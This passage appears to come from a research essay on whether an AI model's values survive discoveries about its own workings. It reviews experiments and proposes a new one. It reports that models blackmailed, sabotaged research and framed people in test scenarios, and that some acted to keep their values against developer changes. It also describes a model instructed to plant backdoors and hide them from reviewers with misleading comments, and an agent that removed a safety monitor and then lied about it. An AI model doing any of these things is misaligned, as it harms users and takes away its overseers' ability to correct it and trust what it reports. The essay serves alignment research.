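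In one of their experiments, a new belief changed how a model pursued a goal it already had. The researchers instructed the model to hide backdoors, or secret ways in for attackers, in the code it wrote for users. They also taught it that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model then sometimes added such comments, although it recognised the claim about reviewers as false when asked to consider it. Because the goal came from an instruction, the experiment doesn't show how a new belief would affect values that a model acquired in training.

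### How deep the belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They compared training on documents with stating the fact in the model's instructions and with editing particular connections inside the model. Editing mostly failed. The other two methods led the model to use the false fact in its work, for instance when it wrote code for a smart oven. The effects could reach quite far, as when a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

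Only the beliefs that came from documents held up under pressure. They barely weakened when researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Models that had learned the claim from their instructions often gave in, while those that had learned it from documents often tried to persuade the second model.

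More time to think made almost no difference either. Slocum and colleagues asked a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to think critically at various lengths, up to about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model seldom reversed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning. The researchers suspect that current training gives models no incentive to criticise deeply held beliefs. The result may be different for today's best systems, which can reason for far longer.

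The researchers also tested the models with *probes*, simple statistical tests that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it represents a statement as true. Standard probes classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true. Stricter probes, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. A model may therefore hold a false belief about a recent event in much the same way as it holds a true one.

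These results show that a model can act on an implanted belief, but a belief about ovens gives nobody a reason to want anything different. Slocum and colleagues did not try to implant moral beliefs, which they mention as a limitation. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports an experiment closer to values, in which researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further from the topics of the conversations, but the training still affected their results on a test of gender bias. The researchers taught the models opinions directly, so the experiment can't show whether a fact would have changed those opinions.

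Four turns of debate is also short compared with a long working session. Wang and colleagues did not thoroughly test whether an implanted belief lasts when a model keeps encountering evidence against it. A model's stated values might change even more easily, since the models that Proma and colleagues tested moved toward other people's ratings after seeing them only once.

### What models read about AI

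A discovery about AI systems might affect a model more than other discoveries would. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

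The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
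|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than training on documents about badly behaved AI, and the effect carried over to situations the documents did not describe. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of this training. It also remained after the later stage in which developers train a model to be a helpful assistant. After that stage, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

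The model that had read extra text about bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after this later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early may make such behaviour easier to train away. So we can't assume a model will become whatever it reads about.

The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and a larger model doing real work might behave differently. The documents showed AI systems choosing one option and explained why they rejected the other, so the models could have learned by imitation, from the reasons, or both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model drew a moral conclusion from a fact. The possibility of imitation complicates any test of how a discovery affects a model's values. If a model reads that scientists have found AI honesty to be a mere trick of training, it may start to lie because the AI in such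 a story would.

### Examples and reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tried to separate the effect of imitating good behaviour from the effect of learning the reasons for it. They tested models in invented situations where the models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

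Another set of examples worked even better for its size. In these, a user facing a moral dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant itself faces no temptation. A small set of these conversations reduced the rate to about 1%, but only if Claude had first rewritten the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than examples alone. I think this is probably right, though the answers with better reasons may also have been better in other ways. The reasons were the explanations the assistant gave the user, and these may not be what led to its choice.

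The same researchers tested what happens when a model learns about its own character. They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's statement of Claude's values and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though neither the documents nor the stories resembled the test. In related experiments, such improvements lasted through later training. Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned about AI in its first training, including from science fiction.

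Telling a model about itself can therefore change what it does. But these documents described the character that Anthropic wanted, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might learn to recite such a description without adopting it. A document saying that Claude cares about honesty tells the model what to value, but one saying that Claude's honesty is a by-product of rewards for pleasing people leaves the model to work out whether this should affect its values. In some experiments, models have acted to keep their current values when they learned that their developers meant to change those values.

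### A system that examines its own goals

A capable system might discover things about its goals without help. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) imagines a future agent, nicknamed SuperClaude, that is friendly, useful and good at long tasks. Such tasks require a lot of thinking, and Herd finds it obvious that a system capable of them would also think about its ultimate goals.

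An AI system's training will have given it several goals that partly conflict. These conflicts may never matter while it answers ordinary questions. But a long chain of reasoning could lead it to cases its developers never thought of, and it might then find that its goals differ from the ones they intended. For example, a system that had always seemed to care about its users' welfare might notice that it cares about their approval, which it could lose by telling them a helpful but unwelcome truth. If it has even a limited memory, it can keep this conclusion and act on it later. Herd doesn't claim to know what the system would conclude, and thinks the difficulty of predicting it is a large part of the danger.

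Dale and Saad worry about a system that comes to doubt its values, whereas Herd's argument requires only that a system find out what its values are. His argument is compatible with the view that values survive discoveries, because a goal could have been wrong from the beginning and become dangerous only when the system understood it clearly.

The best reply is that discovering a mismatch doesn't settle what to do about it. A shopkeeper who finds that her scales read ten grams heavy will have them repaired if she wants to charge fair prices. Similarly, a system that cares about what its developers intended would see the mismatch as a fault and report it. Developers can train a system in advance to reflect in this way, and the results of Kutasov and colleagues give some reason to hope that such training carries over to new situations.

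The reply works only if training got the system's concern for its developers' intentions right. If that concern is weak, the system is like a shopkeeper who makes money from the faulty scales, and it has a reason to keep quiet. Developers can't yet count on systems to report their own faults. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, though this doesn't show that the agent had thought about its goals. So the reply describes a way Herd's story could end well, but it doesn't make the discovery any less likely.

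Herd thinks researchers can begin to study his questions using current models. They could give a model several hours to examine its goals, then save its conclusions and see whether a copy that reads them behaves differently.

### What the laboratories are betting on

Anthropic wants Claude's values to withstand this kind of examination. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. It gives reasons for most of its guidance, and Anthropic thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. The company hopes Claude will think carefully about these values and endorse them as its own.

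A web page also called *Claude’s Constitution* describes how Anthropic tried to find out whether this has happened. Researchers showed the document to four models and asked each 25 times whether they endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its first sentence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently endorsed it, after working through tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%.

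The test is circular because the company trains Claude on the same document it asks Claude about. The results would mean more if researchers also trained other copies on a worse constitution, such as one that permits lying to strangers. If those copies endorsed it just as readily, their endorsement would show only that the training had worked. If they accepted most of it but objected to the lying, reflection would have added something beyond the training.

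OpenAI puts less weight on what the model itself would endorse. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, uses five values to reorganise the company's public description of how its models should behave. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. The company wants models to understand why its principles matter, so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new training methods for this and has yet to publish the results.

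The Spec discusses reflection, but mainly by people. According to the passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should consider how a user might feel after learning more or thinking for longer. It might warn a man that he could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. The model should take the same approach to instructions from OpenAI, including the Spec. It should also support human oversight, accept correction or shutdown, and say so when it disagrees.

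In its document, Anthropic mostly assumes that better understanding improves values. It asks Claude to approach moral questions as openly as unsettled factual ones, which would be reckless if reflection usually made values worse. But it also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even if an argument convinces Claude that ethics requires doing so. This commitment is the one exception, because it has to hold whatever Claude discovers.

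OpenAI's Model Spec relies mainly on keeping a model's values stable. A model may learn a great deal about what people want and apply the Spec to cases nobody foresaw, but it should remain faithful to human intent. The Spec leaves room for people's wishes to improve as they learn more, provided they decide for themselves.

Neither company assumes that discoveries undermine values, but each would face a different problem if they did. A model that held its values because of the reasons it had learned might drop them if it came to reject those reasons. If a model faithful to human intent decided that people's brains contain nothing definite enough to count as an intention, it would, like the gallery robot, have several equally good candidates for what it was supposed to protect. Both companies insist on human oversight partly to guard against such failures, though an agent that had lost its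 other values might also lose its respect for oversight.

### An experiment on discoveries and final values

None of these experiments tests on its own whether a mechanistic discovery changes a final value. Wang, Slocum and their colleagues changed beliefs about facts and did not measure values. Tice, Kutasov and their colleagues measured something closer to values, but their documents showed models how to behave. A better test would implant a mechanistic explanation of a value in a model, without hinting at how the model should respond, and measure whether it still acts on that value.

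Researchers could start with a model that is honest even when honesty gains it nothing. They would also train it to have a prejudice, such as giving less help to people from an invented country called Velia. They would need to make the two values equally strong, checking that the same amount of contrary training weakens both equally. Otherwise the prejudice might fade first just because it was newer.

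They would then make 80 copies of the model and divide them at random into four groups of 20:

1. The first group reads documents reporting that scientists have traced both its honesty and its treatment of Velians to a small set of connections.
2. The second reads the same, and also that these connections grew strong because of an error in how the developers scored its answers.
3. The third reads about an equally accidental origin for its fondness for semicolons.
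4. The fourth gets no documents.

The documents must not say whether the values are good or how any AI system reacted to learning about them, because models may imitate what they read about AI. The third group would show how much the values fade from extra training of any kind. Comparing the first two groups would show whether learning the mechanism behind a value is enough to change it, or whether learning of its accidental origin matters. Street's argument depends on origins, so it gives the first group little reason to change.

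Before measuring any values, the researchers should use the tests developed by Slocum and colleagues to check that the copies believe what they read. Several of the free will experiments failed at this step. The researchers would then put each copy in several hundred situations where a lie would please everyone, do no harm and never be discovered. In other situations, a Velian and someone else would ask for the same help. The researchers should also check that the copies have not changed their minds about the consequences of lying, because a copy that now thinks lies are good for people might lie more often while still caring as much about honesty for its own sake.

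The three views predict different results in the second group, compared with the third.

| View | Honesty | Prejudice against Velians |
|---|---|---|
| Values survive discoveries | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Discoveries undercut values | Weaker | Weaker |
| Discoveries improve values | Unchanged | Weaker |

Calling the last result an improvement relies on our own opinion of prejudice. To avoid this, the researchers could tell unaltered copies of the system about the discovery and ask which changes they would approve of.

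The analysis should count each copy as one result, however many questions it answers, because the same training affects all its answers. Counting each answer separately would be similar to a mistake Vohs and Schooler made with their students. If the rate of honest answers varies between copies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an experiment with 20 copies in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3.6 points.

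Finally, as in the test of Ruthenis's claim about lost faith, the researchers could train the altered copies on reports that the discovery was a mistake. Ruthenis would expect any lost honesty to return. The researchers would also have to give the same reports to copies that had become dishonest through ordinary training, to check that the text itself wasn't teaching honesty.
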